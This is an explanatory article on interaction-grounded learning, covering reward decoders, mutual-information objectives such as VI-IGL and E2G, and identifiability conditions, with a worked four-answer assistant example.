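# Learning reward functions by maximising mutual information with observed behaviour

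## What is a reward decoder, and what does mutual information measure?

A reward decoder is a function that takes a person's reaction to something a machine did and returns the probability that the person got what they wanted. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, normally assumes that the system receives a number called the reward after each action. A reward decoder supplies a substitute when there is no such number. The idea comes from *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a setting, called IGL, where machines must work out what people's signals mean while learning how to act. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) trained the decoder using an objective made of mutual information terms. Mutual information is the standard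 measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The paper's method, VI-IGL, favours decoders whose output accounts for the link between what the machine did and how the person reacted.

### Why a reward can go unobserved

Xie and colleagues open with the example of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its wearer's control signals. The wearer can tell whether the hand closed on the cup, but the arm receives only a stream of measurements, none of them labelled "good". The usual solution is to collect labelled examples and train a classifier on them. Xie and colleagues call this laborious, and in brain-computer interfaces it often needs repeating, because sensors shift and the interpretation of the signals changes over time. A locked-in patient may be unable to supply labels at all.

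Recommender systems have the opposite problem. They collect plenty of behaviour, and engineers commonly treat some of it, usually clicks, as if it were the reward. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti et al., 2022) cites a study of online news reading in which users clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Time spent on a page is not much more reliable, since it also varies with the text's topic, readability and length.

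Chat assistants are the newest case. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet, demands YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." A human reader can tell roughly what score the user would have given, even though the reply doesn't include one. *UPSHIFT* (2026) models the user's satisfaction as a latent utility, a quantity in the user's judgment that the model cannot observe. Follow-up messages are indirect evidence of this utility, on the assumption that users who step in are, on average, trying to get a response they will like better. But a particular follow-up may simply move on to the next part of the task. Signals other than messages can be ambiguous too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a user's copying of an answer as the joint result of liking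 it and bothering to act, so the absence of a copy could mean that the user disliked the answer or just didn't bother to copy it.

It is unclear how much usable evidence such reactions contain. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two large logs of real chatbot conversations to test whether the content of users' feedback, beyond whether it was positive or negative, could improve a model. The content helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex questions.

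### The setting, and a small example

In each round of IGL, the learner receives a context X, the situation at hand, and takes an action A from a finite set. The environment then produces a latent reward R, which is 0 or 1, and feedback Y, which can be anything from a gesture to a brain recording. The learner sees Y but not R. A policy π assigns probabilities to actions in each context, and its expected return V(π) is the average latent reward from following π. The aim is to find the policy with the highest V(π) using only triples of context, action and feedback.

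Supervised learning data include the right action for every context, and contextual bandit data include the reward for the one action the learner took. IGL data include neither, so the learner has less information than in either of these better-known settings.

The binary reward is a simplification, and Maghakian and colleagues add a third value for active dissatisfaction. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the setting to multi-step interactions in which the person reacts only once, at the end.

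Now a case small enough to compute by hand. An assistant faces a question with four candidate answers, exactly one of them right, and the right one is equally likely to be in any of the four positions. The assistant picks at random. The user then smiles or frowns, and the reaction is true to the reward 90% of the time: nine right answers in ten get a smile, and nine wrong answers in ten get a frown. The question with its list of answers is X, the pick is A, the correctness of the pick is R, and the user's face is Y. The random policy has an expected return of 0.25. Multiplying out the probabilities gives the joint distribution of reward and reaction:

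| | Smile | Frown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (R = 1) | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Wrong answer (R = 0) | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

### Reward functions and reward decoders

A reward function scores situations and actions. In the example, it returns 1 for the right answer to a question and 0 for the other three, so anyone who had it could answer every question without looking at the user's face. A reward decoder takes the feedback as its input instead. Xie and colleagues define it as a function ψ(y) that approximates the expected reward given the feedback, E[R | Y = y]. In the example, the best possible decoder returns the probability that the answer was right. From the table, this is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75 after a smile and 0.025 / 0.70, or about 0.036, after a frown.

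The decoder contains no information about the questions, and the reward function contains none about the user's face. Zhang and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for the reward function, which takes context, state and action, and the decoder, which takes context, feedback and state. Maghakian and colleagues also distinguish a reward predictor, P(r | a, x), from a reward decoder, P(r | y, x).

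A decoder assigns a reward to each round in a log of past rounds, and a standard contextual bandit algorithm then trains a policy as if those rewards had been observed. The decoder cannot choose actions itself because it relies on feedback, such as a smile or frown, that arrives only after an action is chosen. In VI-IGL, the decoded reward R_ψ is a random 0 or 1 drawn with the probability that the decoder outputs.

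Some reward decoders take the context and the action as inputs as well as the feedback, for instance because the same gesture means different things from different people. Such a decoder could learn to ignore the feedback and score the action directly, which would make it a reward function.

The 0.75 figure depends on the assistant as much as on the user. Suppose the assistant improves until it is right 80% of the time, while the user's habits stay the same. A smile now accompanies a right answer in 0.72 of rounds and a wrong one in 0.02, so it indicates a right answer with probability 0.72 / 0.74, or about 97%. A decoder that is well calibrated on data from one policy may therefore not be well calibrated on data from another.

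The calculations above use a table that a real learner does not have, because its first two rows require knowing R. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) shows that without further assumptions the problem is unsolvable, even when the feedback determines the reward perfectly. The most common assumption is conditional independence, which means that the feedback depends on context and action only through the reward. The smiling-user example satisfies this assumption by construction.

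### Measuring what a reaction carries

How often a reaction is right is a poor measure of its quality, for a reason Shannon (1948) explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary symbols per second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and noise corrupts one symbol in 100. Subtracting the errors suggests that 990 bits per second get through, but this is too high because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the line carried pure noise, half the symbols would still match by chance, and the same method would give 500 bits per second, even though the receiver could do just as well by flipping a coin. Shannon's measure gives 919 bits per second in the first case and zero in the second.

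The same problem arises in the smile example, where a user who frowned at everything would agree with the latent reward 75% of the time but reveal nothing about it.

**Entropy** is the uncertainty in a variable, and roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to pin it down:

H(R) = Σ p(r) log₂ (1/p(r))

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the latent reward, the two terms are 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 0.500 and 0.75 × log₂ (4/3) = 0.311, so H(R) = 0.811 bits. This is less than the 1 bit of a fair coin because "wrong" has a probability of 0.75. Conditional entropy, H(R | Y), is the average uncertainty about R that remains once Y is known.

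**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log₂ (P(z)/Q(z))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from a distribution P using a code designed for a distribution Q. It is never negative, it is zero only when P and Q are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

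**Mutual information** is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another. It is also the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(Y;R) = H(R) − H(R | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R) = D(P(Y,R) ‖ P(Y)P(R))

It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For the example the middle form is the quickest:

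- The user smiles 30% of the time, so H(Y) = 0.3 × log₂ (1/0.3) + 0.7 × log₂ (1/0.7) = 0.521 + 0.360 = 0.881 bits.
- Once the reward is known, the only remaining doubt is whether this is one of the misleading reactions, which have probability 0.1. So H(Y | R) = 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ (10/9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.
- The difference is I(Y;R) = 0.412 bits.

So a reaction that is right 90% of the time delivers only about half of the 0.811 bits there are to learn.

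If we use H(R | Y) instead, a smile doesn't reduce the observer's uncertainty. It raises the probability of a right answer from 0.25 to 0.75, and those two distributions have the same entropy. The smile is still informative, because it switches the observer from a fairly confident "wrong" to an equally confident "right". The KL form captures this switch because it measures how far the belief has moved, which is 0.79 bits after a smile and 0.25 bits after a frown. Weighting these by how often each occurs gives 0.3 × 0.79 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.412 bits again.

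Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other but not the direction of the dependence, which matters a good deal for reward learning. If the user frowned at right answers and smiled at wrong ones with the same reliability, I(Y;R) would still be 0.412 bits.

**Conditional mutual information**, I(U;V | W), is the mutual information between U and V once W is known, averaged over the values of W. It can be larger or smaller than the unconditional mutual information. In the example, the position of the assistant's pick alone carries no information about the user's face, because each position is right a quarter of the time, so I(Y;A) = 0. Once the question is known, the position determines whether the pick was right, and I(Y;A | X) is 0.412 bits. Conditioning on the reward instead lowers the mutual information. When R is known, context and action add nothing about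 the face, so I(Y; X,A | R) = 0. Hu and colleagues point out that this last equation is the conditional independence assumption expressed as mutual information.

The **chain rule** splits information into successive contributions, what the first variable reveals plus what the second adds:

I(Y; U,V) = I(Y;U) + I(Y; V | U)

The chain rule gives two ways to split the mutual information between the reaction and the reward, context and action together. Counting the reward first gives I(Y;R) + I(Y; X,A | R) = 0.412 + 0. Counting context and action first gives I(Y; X,A) + I(Y; R | X,A), where the second term is zero because the question and pick together determine whether the answer is right. The two totals must be equal, so I(Y; X,A) is also 0.412 bits. I(Y; X,A) is more useful to a learner than I(Y;R) because the log contains X, A and Y but not R.

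The match is exact only because the example's reward is deterministic. If R were partly random, context and action would carry less information about the reaction than the reward does. This follows from the **data-processing inequality**: when U influences W only through V, I(U;W) cannot exceed I(U;V) or I(V;W). Processing V therefore cannot add information about U. The same limit applies to a decoder whose only input is Y, so its output can carry at most 0.412 bits about the latent reward. How much it keeps depends on its form. The rule "smile means 1, frown means 0" keeps all 0.412 bits. Drawing R_ψ at random from the calibrated probabilities, 0.75 and 0.036, keeps only about 0.22 bits because the draw adds noise.

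These sums are easy to compute from a table with four cells. With images or brain recordings in place of smiles, there is no such table, so practical methods use variational bounds, which replace the sum with an optimisation over samples.

### Noisily rational choice

A smile is a reaction whose meaning the learner has to discover. Much other work on learning rewards starts from choices and assumes their meaning in advance. The standard assumption is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality: people pick better options more often, but not always. If a person chooses from a set C, the probability of option c is

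P(c) = exp(κ r(c)) / Σ exp(κ r(c′)), with the sum over all c′ in C

where r is the reward function and κ ≥ 0 says how reliably the person picks the better option. At κ = 0 the choice is random, and as κ grows without limit the person always takes a best option. Between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, the person picks the better one 90% of the time when κ = ln 9, about 2.2, which makes such a choice as reliable as the smile in the example.

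Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the exponential form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. It has the maximum entropy of all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within some margin of the best, so it assumes the least beyond that margin. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller κ. They also show how widely the model applies. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen between pressing the button, which stops the robot where it is, and leaving it alone, which lets the robot carry on. The press is then evidence that stopping has the higher reward.

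With C and κ fixed, we can use Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the reward function after each observed choice, without training a separate decoder. However, the modeller has to supply both C and κ. Jeon and colleagues warn that the set of options is often implicit, as when a person demonstrates a task and could have moved in many other ways, and that a wrong guess about that set can make the inferred reward worse.

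## When can an unseen reward be recovered from reactions to an agent's actions?

Xie and colleagues proved that an interaction-grounded learner can find a near-optimal policy without being told what the reactions mean, provided three conditions hold. The feedback must carry information about the latent reward, it must depend on the context and the action only through that reward, and random actions must usually fail. Without the last condition, the learner could not tell approval from disapproval.

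### What conditional independence provides

The second condition is the conditional independence assumption, which says that, given the reward, the reaction doesn't depend on the context or the action. Formally, P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | r) for every context x, action a, reward r and reaction y. Feedback therefore has only two distributions, one for successful rounds and one for failed rounds, and both stay the same whatever policy the learner follows. For the four-answer assistant, the chance of a smile is 90% after a successful round and 10% after a failed one.

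The assumption can easily fail. Suppose one of the three wrong answers to every question is a joke, and the user always smiles at it. An assistant that always picks the joke gets a smile every time, while one that is always right gets a smile 90% of the time. Any method that treats smiles as success will score the assistant that picks the joke higher.

Xie and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has their own words for approval and annoyance, but unreasonable for raw brain recordings, where each measurement resembles the one before it. They point out that neuroscientists routinely subtract the predictable effects of the experimental condition before further analysis, which may make the assumption approximately true. Hu and colleagues note that the assumption still holds if noise is independent of the other variables, but may fail if the noise is correlated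 with the context or the action. Later methods relax the assumption to let feedback depend on the person or on the action taken.

### Subtracting the return of a bad policy

The learner cannot compute the expected return V(π), but it can compute a decoded return V(π, ψ), which is the average output of the decoder ψ when the policy π chooses the actions. The obvious approach is to find the policy and decoder that together maximise the decoded return.

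The plan can fail in two ways. A decoder that outputs 1 for every reaction gives every policy a perfect decoded return, so it always scores best but gives the learner no information. A decoder that swaps good and bad produces a decoded return that rises as the true return falls, so the learner learns to annoy its user.

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to compare each policy with one that the designer already knows to be bad, π_bad, and to maximise the difference V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ). Usually π_bad picks actions at random. To see what the difference measures, sort the rounds by their latent reward. Write m₁ for the decoder's average output after a success and m₀ for its average output after a failure. Under π, a fraction V(π) of rounds succeed and the rest fail, so

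V(π, ψ) = m₀ + V(π) × (m₁ − m₀)

This step relies on conditional independence, because without it m₁ and m₀ would change with the policy. The same formula holds for π_bad, with the same m₁ and m₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ

where Δψ = m₁ − m₀ is how much higher the decoder's output is, on average, after a success than after a failure.

The left side uses only quantities the learner can estimate. The right side is the true return, shifted by a constant and multiplied by a number that does not depend on π. So if Δψ is positive, ranking policies by the left side ranks them by their true return, even when the decoder makes many mistakes, because the mistakes shrink all the gaps between policies by the same factor.

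Physicists use the same fact to sort particle collisions. *Classification without labels* (2017) considers two mixed samples of signal and background, one with more signal than the other. Its main theorem is that an optimal classifier for separating the two mixtures is also optimal for separating signal from background, even when the proportions are unknown. In IGL, the mixtures are the reactions to π and the reactions to π_bad, and successes correspond to the signal. The physicists know which mixture contains more signal, but an IGL learner has to find a policy that produces such a mixture.

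The size of Δψ determines how much data this takes. The decoder with the largest Δψ outputs 1 for each reaction that is more likely after a success than after a failure, and 0 for the others. In the example, it outputs 1 after a smile and 0 after a frown, so Δψ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The calibrated decoder, which outputs 0.75 after a smile and 0.036 after a frown, has a Δψ of only 0.57. So although Xie and colleagues motivate ψ as an estimate of the expected reward given the feedback, their objective does not favour calibrated estimates. This has an advantage, because calibrated outputs would have to change as the assistant improves, while the outputs of 1 and 0 stay the same.

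Once the learner has enough data to avoid the swapped solution, Xie and colleagues bound the learned policy's shortfall by 2ε/Δψ, where Δψ is the value for the best available decoder and ε is a statistical error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. If a user's reactions are right 60% of the time, Δψ is 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the same guarantee needs about sixteen times as much data.

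### Telling good from bad

The subtraction eliminates the decoder that always outputs 1, because its Δψ is zero. It does not eliminate the swapped decoder. If Δψ is negative and the policy is worse than π_bad, the two minus signs cancel and the objective is positive again. Here are the candidates for the four-answer assistant, each decoder with the policy that suits it best:

| Decoder | Policy | Decoded return | Decoded return of random picks | Difference |
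|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Any | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Smile = 1, frown = 0 | Always right | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Smile = 0, frown = 1 | Always wrong | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The useless decoder has the highest decoded return, and the other two tie. The learner instead compares solutions by the difference, which is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 for the correct solution and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the swapped one. It picks the correct one because a random pick can be improved by more than it can be worsened.

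Only the top of the ranking is reliable, because the swapped solution can still put lower policies in the wrong order. The learner fits the decoder and the policy together, so a policy worse than random can score fairly well with a swapped decoder. The always-wrong assistant scores 0.2 this way, which ranks it above an assistant that is right 40% of the time and scores only 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 with the correct decoder.

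With two candidate answers, even the highest-scoring solution may be wrong. Random picks are right half the time, so the correct and swapped solutions both score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The learner cannot tell them apart, and more data will not help. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* shows more generally that every environment has a mirror environment in which every reward is reversed but the observed data are identical. With two answers, one user might want the first and smile when pleased, while another wants the second and smiles when displeased, so both smile at the first answer.

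With four answers, the mirror environment still exists. Its user likes three of the four answers and frowns to show approval, which produces exactly the same log as a user who likes one answer and smiles at it. The designer can rule out the mirror environment, but only by building in the assumption that random picks usually fail, because the log alone cannot distinguish the two users.

If that assurance is false, the method can learn the user's preferences in reverse. Suppose a user finds three of the four answers acceptable and smiles at them. The correct solution then scores 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and the swapped one scores 0.6, so the learner will settle on the one answer the user dislikes, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. This matters for any assistant whose arbitrary answers are mostly good enough.

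Xie and colleagues state the requirement as an identifiability assumption. For the best policy π* and the best decoder ψ*, there must be some η > 0 such that

(V(π*) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ* ≥ V(π_bad) + η

The left side is the score of the correct solution. On the right, V(π_bad) is the most a swapped solution can score, since returns are never below 0 and Δψ is never below −1. The margin η protects against errors from finite samples. In the four-answer example, 0.6 exceeds 0.25 by 0.35, so the assumption holds. It never holds when there are two answers and π_bad picks at random, no matter how clear the feedback is. A designer with only two actions therefore needs a baseline that is wrong well over half the time.

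The inequality is stricter than it needs to be when the scores are calculated exactly. It allows for a swapped decoder with a Δψ of −1, which no decoder can reach when the reactions are noisy. Suppose the user's reactions are right only 60% of the time. The correct solution then scores 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, which is less than 0.25, so the assumption fails. But the swapped solution scores only 0.05, so with enough data the learner would still choose correctly. Hu and colleagues object that requiring such well-separated feedback is restrictive in practice, which is a fair criticism of the guarantee. In this example, though, the extra noise only slows learning.

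Later versions of IGL keep some form of this requirement. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to each context separately. The expected rewards of the K actions must add up to no more than α, for some α below K/2, and the best action's expected reward must exceed α/(K − α). If there are four answers and one is right, α is 1 and the best answer's expected reward must exceed 1/3. In the 2026 extension to multi-step tasks, Zhang and colleagues also allow states in which every action has the same expected reward, such as a conversation stuck on "I don't know". The value of such a state cannot be learned from feedback, so the designer has to supply it.

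### Explore, fit, exploit

The calculations so far treat averages as exact. E2G, short for Explore-Exploit Ground learning, is Xie and colleagues' algorithm for a learner that gathers its data as it goes. It repeats three steps:

1. Take one action at random and add the context, action and feedback to an exploration log.
2. Fit a policy and a decoder to the whole log by maximising the average of K × π(a | x) × ψ(y), minus the average of ψ(y).
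3. Follow the fitted policy for some number of rounds, then return to step 1.

The first average in step 2 estimates the decoded return of a policy π the learner has not yet tried. Random play chooses each of the K actions with probability 1/K, so multiplying by K × π(a | x) gives each logged round the weight it would have had under π. The second average is the decoded return of random play, which can be computed directly from the log. The learner never adds rounds from step 3 to the log.

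E2G skips step 3 at first, because a policy fitted too early might be the swapped one. It initially explores for about 2K²/η² rounds, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of policies and decoders under consideration. With K = 4 and η = 0.35, that is about 261 rounds, not counting the logarithmic factor. After this initial exploration, the exploitation runs lengthen with the square root of the number of exploration rounds.

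This schedule is hard to follow literally because η depends on returns that the learner never sees. Xie and colleagues offer a check that needs only an upper limit on V(π_bad). A swapped solution's true score cannot exceed V(π_bad), so if the fitted pair scores above the limit by more than the statistical error, its decoder must not be swapped. In the example, any score clearly above 0.25 is enough. But the check depends on the designer being right about π_bad. If three of the four answers are acceptable, a designer who wrongly believes that V(π_bad) is 0.25 will see a score of 0.6 and approve the swapped solution.

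Xie and colleagues measure E2G by its regret, the total reward it loses over T rounds compared with following the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove with high probability that the regret is at most on the order of

K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / Δψ + 2K²/η²

The second term is the loss from the initial exploration and grows at most logarithmically with T. The first term grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round tends to zero, but halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

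Much of this bound comes from alternating between exploring and exploiting, which E2G takes from Epoch-Greedy, an algorithm for learners that observe their rewards. Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a regret of order T^(2/3) for that easier problem. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) gives the same K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) form and notes that the bound is weaker than that of a rival algorithm, EXP4. So hiding the reward does not worsen the growth rate relative to Epoch-Greedy, but it adds the initial exploration and divides the main term by Δψ, which multiplies that term by 1.25 in the example. Xie and colleagues prove only an upper bound, so it remains unclear whether a different IGL algorithm could match the faster bandit methods.

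### Why clustering the reactions is not enough

E2G fits its decoder and policy jointly, which is awkward to optimise. Xie and colleagues use ten versions of a digit-guessing game to show that a simpler approach cannot work in general. That approach is to sort the reactions into two groups, label one of them as reward, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the result.

In each version, the context is a picture of a handwritten digit, the action is a guess at which digit it is, and the feedback is another picture. In version 3, a right guess produces a picture of a 3, and a wrong guess produces a picture of one of the other nine digits, all equally likely. The other versions work the same way, but each uses a different digit to signal a right guess.

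If the learner guesses at random, one guess in ten is right, so in version 3 the digit 3 appears a tenth of the time. The remaining rounds are split equally among the other nine digits, so each of those also appears a tenth of the time. The same holds in every version, so the feedback pictures have the same distribution in all ten. A method that uses only these pictures must therefore produce the same decoder for every version.

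Whatever that decoder is, it gives some digit the lowest average reward. Suppose that digit is 0. In version 0, a picture of a 0 signals success, so the decoder rates successes below failures. A bandit algorithm that optimises this reward perfectly will avoid every right answer, and its true return is zero. This is Theorem 6 in the paper, and it holds even with unlimited data. The standard way to label clusters also fails here. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) describes earlier work on brain-computer interfaces that identifies clusters by size when one kind of response is known to be rarer. In the digit game all ten clusters are the same size, so knowing that a tenth of guesses succeed does not reveal which cluster means success.

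The IGL objective succeeds because it also uses the contexts and actions. In version 3, a policy that names every digit correctly raises the share of 3s from 10% to 100%, so a decoder that outputs 1 only for a 3 scores 0.9. A policy can raise the share of 5s only from 10% to 11%, by naming every digit incorrectly. The fully swapped decoder, which rewards everything except a 3, scores 0.1.

Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved a related result for ordinary classification in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*. One pool of unlabelled examples is not enough to estimate an arbitrary classifier's error without bias, but two pools are enough if their class proportions are known and different. They also warn that even perfect clustering may classify badly, because a cluster need not correspond to a class. Random play supplies one pool of reactions. The IGL learner creates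 a second pool, with a different share of successes, by reweighting the rounds according to a policy. It must assume that random play mostly fails, but unlike Lu and colleagues' method, it does not need the exact shares.

### Guessing digits in practice

Xie and colleagues tested their method on an easier version of the digit game. A right guess always produced a picture of a 1 and a wrong guess always a picture of a 0, so the feedback had no noise. They collected 60,000 rounds of random guessing, used simple linear models throughout, and repeated the experiment 16 times. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the correct labels and a contextual bandit on the true reward of each guess.

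| What the learner sees | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label (supervised learning) | 90.62% | 1.02 |
| The true reward for its guess (contextual bandit) | 85.58% | 4.50 |
| A picture of a 1 or a 0 (IGL) | 82.21% | 4.33 |

Replacing the label with a reward for one guess lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Replacing the reward with an unexplained picture lowered it by only about three more, less than the typical variation between runs. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so IGL clearly found the right direction.

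The correct solution has the highest score, but the swapped one is a local optimum, and Xie and colleagues found that training easily ended up there. They added two safeguards against this. The first restarts training until the score passes a threshold, but it needs a lot of data to be reliable, usually too much for a learner that has to act while it learns. The second replaces ψ with 1 − ψ if more than half of the decoder's outputs on the random rounds are above 0.5, on the assumption that random guesses are mostly wrong. The experiment therefore uses the assumption about π_bad twice, in the objective and in this explicit correction.

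Xie and colleagues also concede that clustering could solve this task. The zeros and ones form two distinct groups, and the smaller one must be the reward. The experiment shows that the joint objective can be optimised in practice but does not test the advantage over clustering that Theorem 6 establishes.

Real brain signals are harder to decode without labels, but Grizou and colleagues offer some evidence that it can be done. They recorded 29 people who each kept a particular face in mind while looking at a series of other faces, which gave 9,234 pairs of a face and a brain response. For each candidate for the remembered face, their algorithm calculates how far each displayed face is from the candidate and trains a model to predict those distances from the brain responses. It scores the candidate by how much lower the prediction error is with the real responses than with shuffled ones, and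 the best candidate is the one with the highest score. These scores correlated with people's judgments of similarity, and in a study with 53 participants the faces that the algorithm generated were indistinguishable from the target.

However, the algorithm replaces labels with the assumption that brain responses track distance in a particular mathematical space of faces, which is far more specific than assuming that random actions usually fail. The test was also an offline analysis. The participants had remembered different faces, so Grizou and colleagues generated new stimuli that preserved each response's original distance but shared a single target. The algorithm did not have to choose its next action based on what it had decoded so far, which an IGL learner must do.

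## Which information objective picks out the reward?

Xie and colleagues assume conditional independence and then search for a policy and a decoder together. Hu and colleagues turn the assumption into the training target, by looking for a decoded reward that leaves the feedback with nothing more to reveal about context and action. VI-IGL fits the decoder by minimising

I(Y; X,A | R_ψ) − β × I(X,A; R_ψ)

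and only then trains a policy on the decoded rewards. The designer chooses the information weight β, which is a positive number.

### What the two terms do

The first term is the information the reaction still carries about the question and the pick once the decoded reward is known. In the four-answer example, this term is zero for the true reward and the full 0.412 bits for a constant decoder, whose output carries no information.

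The second term equals H(R_ψ) − H(R_ψ | X,A). It is large when the decoder uses its two labels about equally often and always gives the same label to the same action in the same context. The objective subtracts this term, so such decoders get lower (better) scores.

The reason for adding it comes from the chain rule, which gives

I(Y; X,A | R_ψ) = I(Y; X,A) + I(Y; R_ψ | X,A) − I(Y; R_ψ)

The data fix I(Y; X,A). A decoder that ignores the feedback and scores the context and action directly makes I(Y; R_ψ | X,A) zero. Only raising I(Y; R_ψ) can then lower the first term, which means tracking the observed reactions as closely as possible. Hu and colleagues worry that such a decoder will overfit and so perform badly when the feedback is noisy.

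In the example, the second term can distinguish the true reward from a copy of the face, which is misleading one time in ten, even when the first term cannot. Suppose the decoder sees the question, the pick and the face. The first term is then zero for both candidates, because someone who already knows the face learns nothing more from seeing it. The second term is 0.811 bits for the true reward, because the question and the pick determine whether the answer is right, but only 0.412 bits for the copied face, because they predict the face imperfectly. Any positive β therefore ranks the true reward above the copied face.

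The second term helps less against ordinary overfitting, where the decoder memorises a finite log. Suppose every question appears only once, and a very flexible decoder memorises which face followed each question and pick. If the information terms are computed exactly from that log, the memorised faces make the first term zero and carry 0.881 bits about context and action, more than the true reward's 0.811. Both terms then favour the memorised noise. Preventing this requires something else, such as limits on the decoder or held-out data.

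### What Theorem 4.3 guarantees

Hu and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 limits how far the best decoder can stray from conditional independence. It assumes that the true reward satisfies conditional independence, and it adds a realizability condition: the set of decoders under consideration must contain at least one whose decoded reward makes the first term exactly zero. Any decoder that minimises the objective then satisfies

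I(Y; X,A | R_ψ) ≤ β × (log 2 − I(Y; R))

The theorem also shows that a decoder seeing only feedback is optimal if and only if it makes the first term zero, whatever the value of β.

Realizability guarantees a decoder ψ̃ for which the first term of the objective is zero. Given its decoded reward, the feedback is therefore independent of context and action, and the data-processing inequality gives I(X,A; R_ψ̃) ≥ I(X,A; Y). Its score is then at most −β × I(X,A; Y). The optimal decoder scores no higher, so its first term is at most β × (I(X,A; R_ψ) − I(X,A; Y)). The bound follows because the decoded reward is binary, which limits I(X,A; R_ψ) to log 2, and because I(X,A; Y) equals I(Y; R) when context and action determine the reward.

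In their version of the proof, Hu and colleagues also claim that I(X,A; R) equals I(Y; R), which is false for noisy feedback. In the example, these are 0.811 and 0.412 bits. The bound still holds because the argument needs only I(X,A; R) ≥ I(Y; R). If the reward is partly random given the context and action, however, the argument supports a weaker bound, with I(X,A; Y) in place of I(Y; R).

In bits, log 2 is 1, so the example's bound is 0.588β. The first term cannot exceed the entropy of the user's face, 0.881 bits, so the bound guarantees nothing once β passes about 1.5. Hu and colleagues mostly use β = 10. They also mostly use feedback-only decoders, to which the stronger part of the theorem applies.

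Conditional independence also doesn't single out the true reward, because other variables can have the same property. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, study when mutual information can recover a hidden label from two sources of information that are independent given that label. They point out that either source also meets this condition in place of the label, since the two sources are trivially independent once one of them is known. Even with an extra condition that rules out these solutions, they recover the label only up to a relabelling of its values. When one source has the same possible values as the hidden label, as in learning from noisy labels, they find it impossible to exclude the other solutions without side information. This is the case when a smile or frown stands in for a binary reward.

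### If the decoder sees only feedback

The objective simplifies a great deal when the decoder's only input is Y. Hu and colleagues do not write out this simplification, but it takes only two applications of the chain rule. Context and action can influence the decoded reward only through the feedback, so I(X,A; R_ψ | Y) = 0. Now count the information that context and action share with the feedback and the decoded reward together. Taking the feedback first gives I(X,A; Y) + 0. Taking the decoded reward first gives I(X,A; R_ψ) + I(X,A; Y | R_ψ). The totals are equal, so

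I(Y; X,A | R_ψ) = I(X,A; Y) − I(X,A; R_ψ)

and the whole objective becomes

I(X,A; Y) − (1 + β) × I(X,A; R_ψ)

The data fix I(X,A; Y), and 1 + β is positive, so minimising the objective is the same as maximising I(X,A; R_ψ), the information that the decoded reward carries about context and action. The value of β therefore does not affect which decoder is best. Even β = 0 gives the same decoder, because the first term already contains the second. If changing β alters the results of a feedback-only decoder in practice, the cause must be how the terms are estimated and trained.

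The scores for the four-answer assistant, in bits, are as follows:

| Decoder | I(X,A; R_ψ) | First term | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile = 1, frown = 0 | 0.412 | 0 | −0.412β |
| Smile = 0, frown = 1 | 0.412 | 0 | −0.412β |
| Random draw with probability 0.75 after a smile, 0.036 after a frown | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.196 − 0.216β |
| Constant | 0 | 0.412 | 0.412 |

The constant decoder, which had the highest decoded return, now scores worst. The correct decoder and its reverse score exactly the same, so maximising the objective doesn't determine which to use. Hu and colleagues choose between them afterwards by assuming, as Xie and colleagues do, that the logged actions mostly failed.

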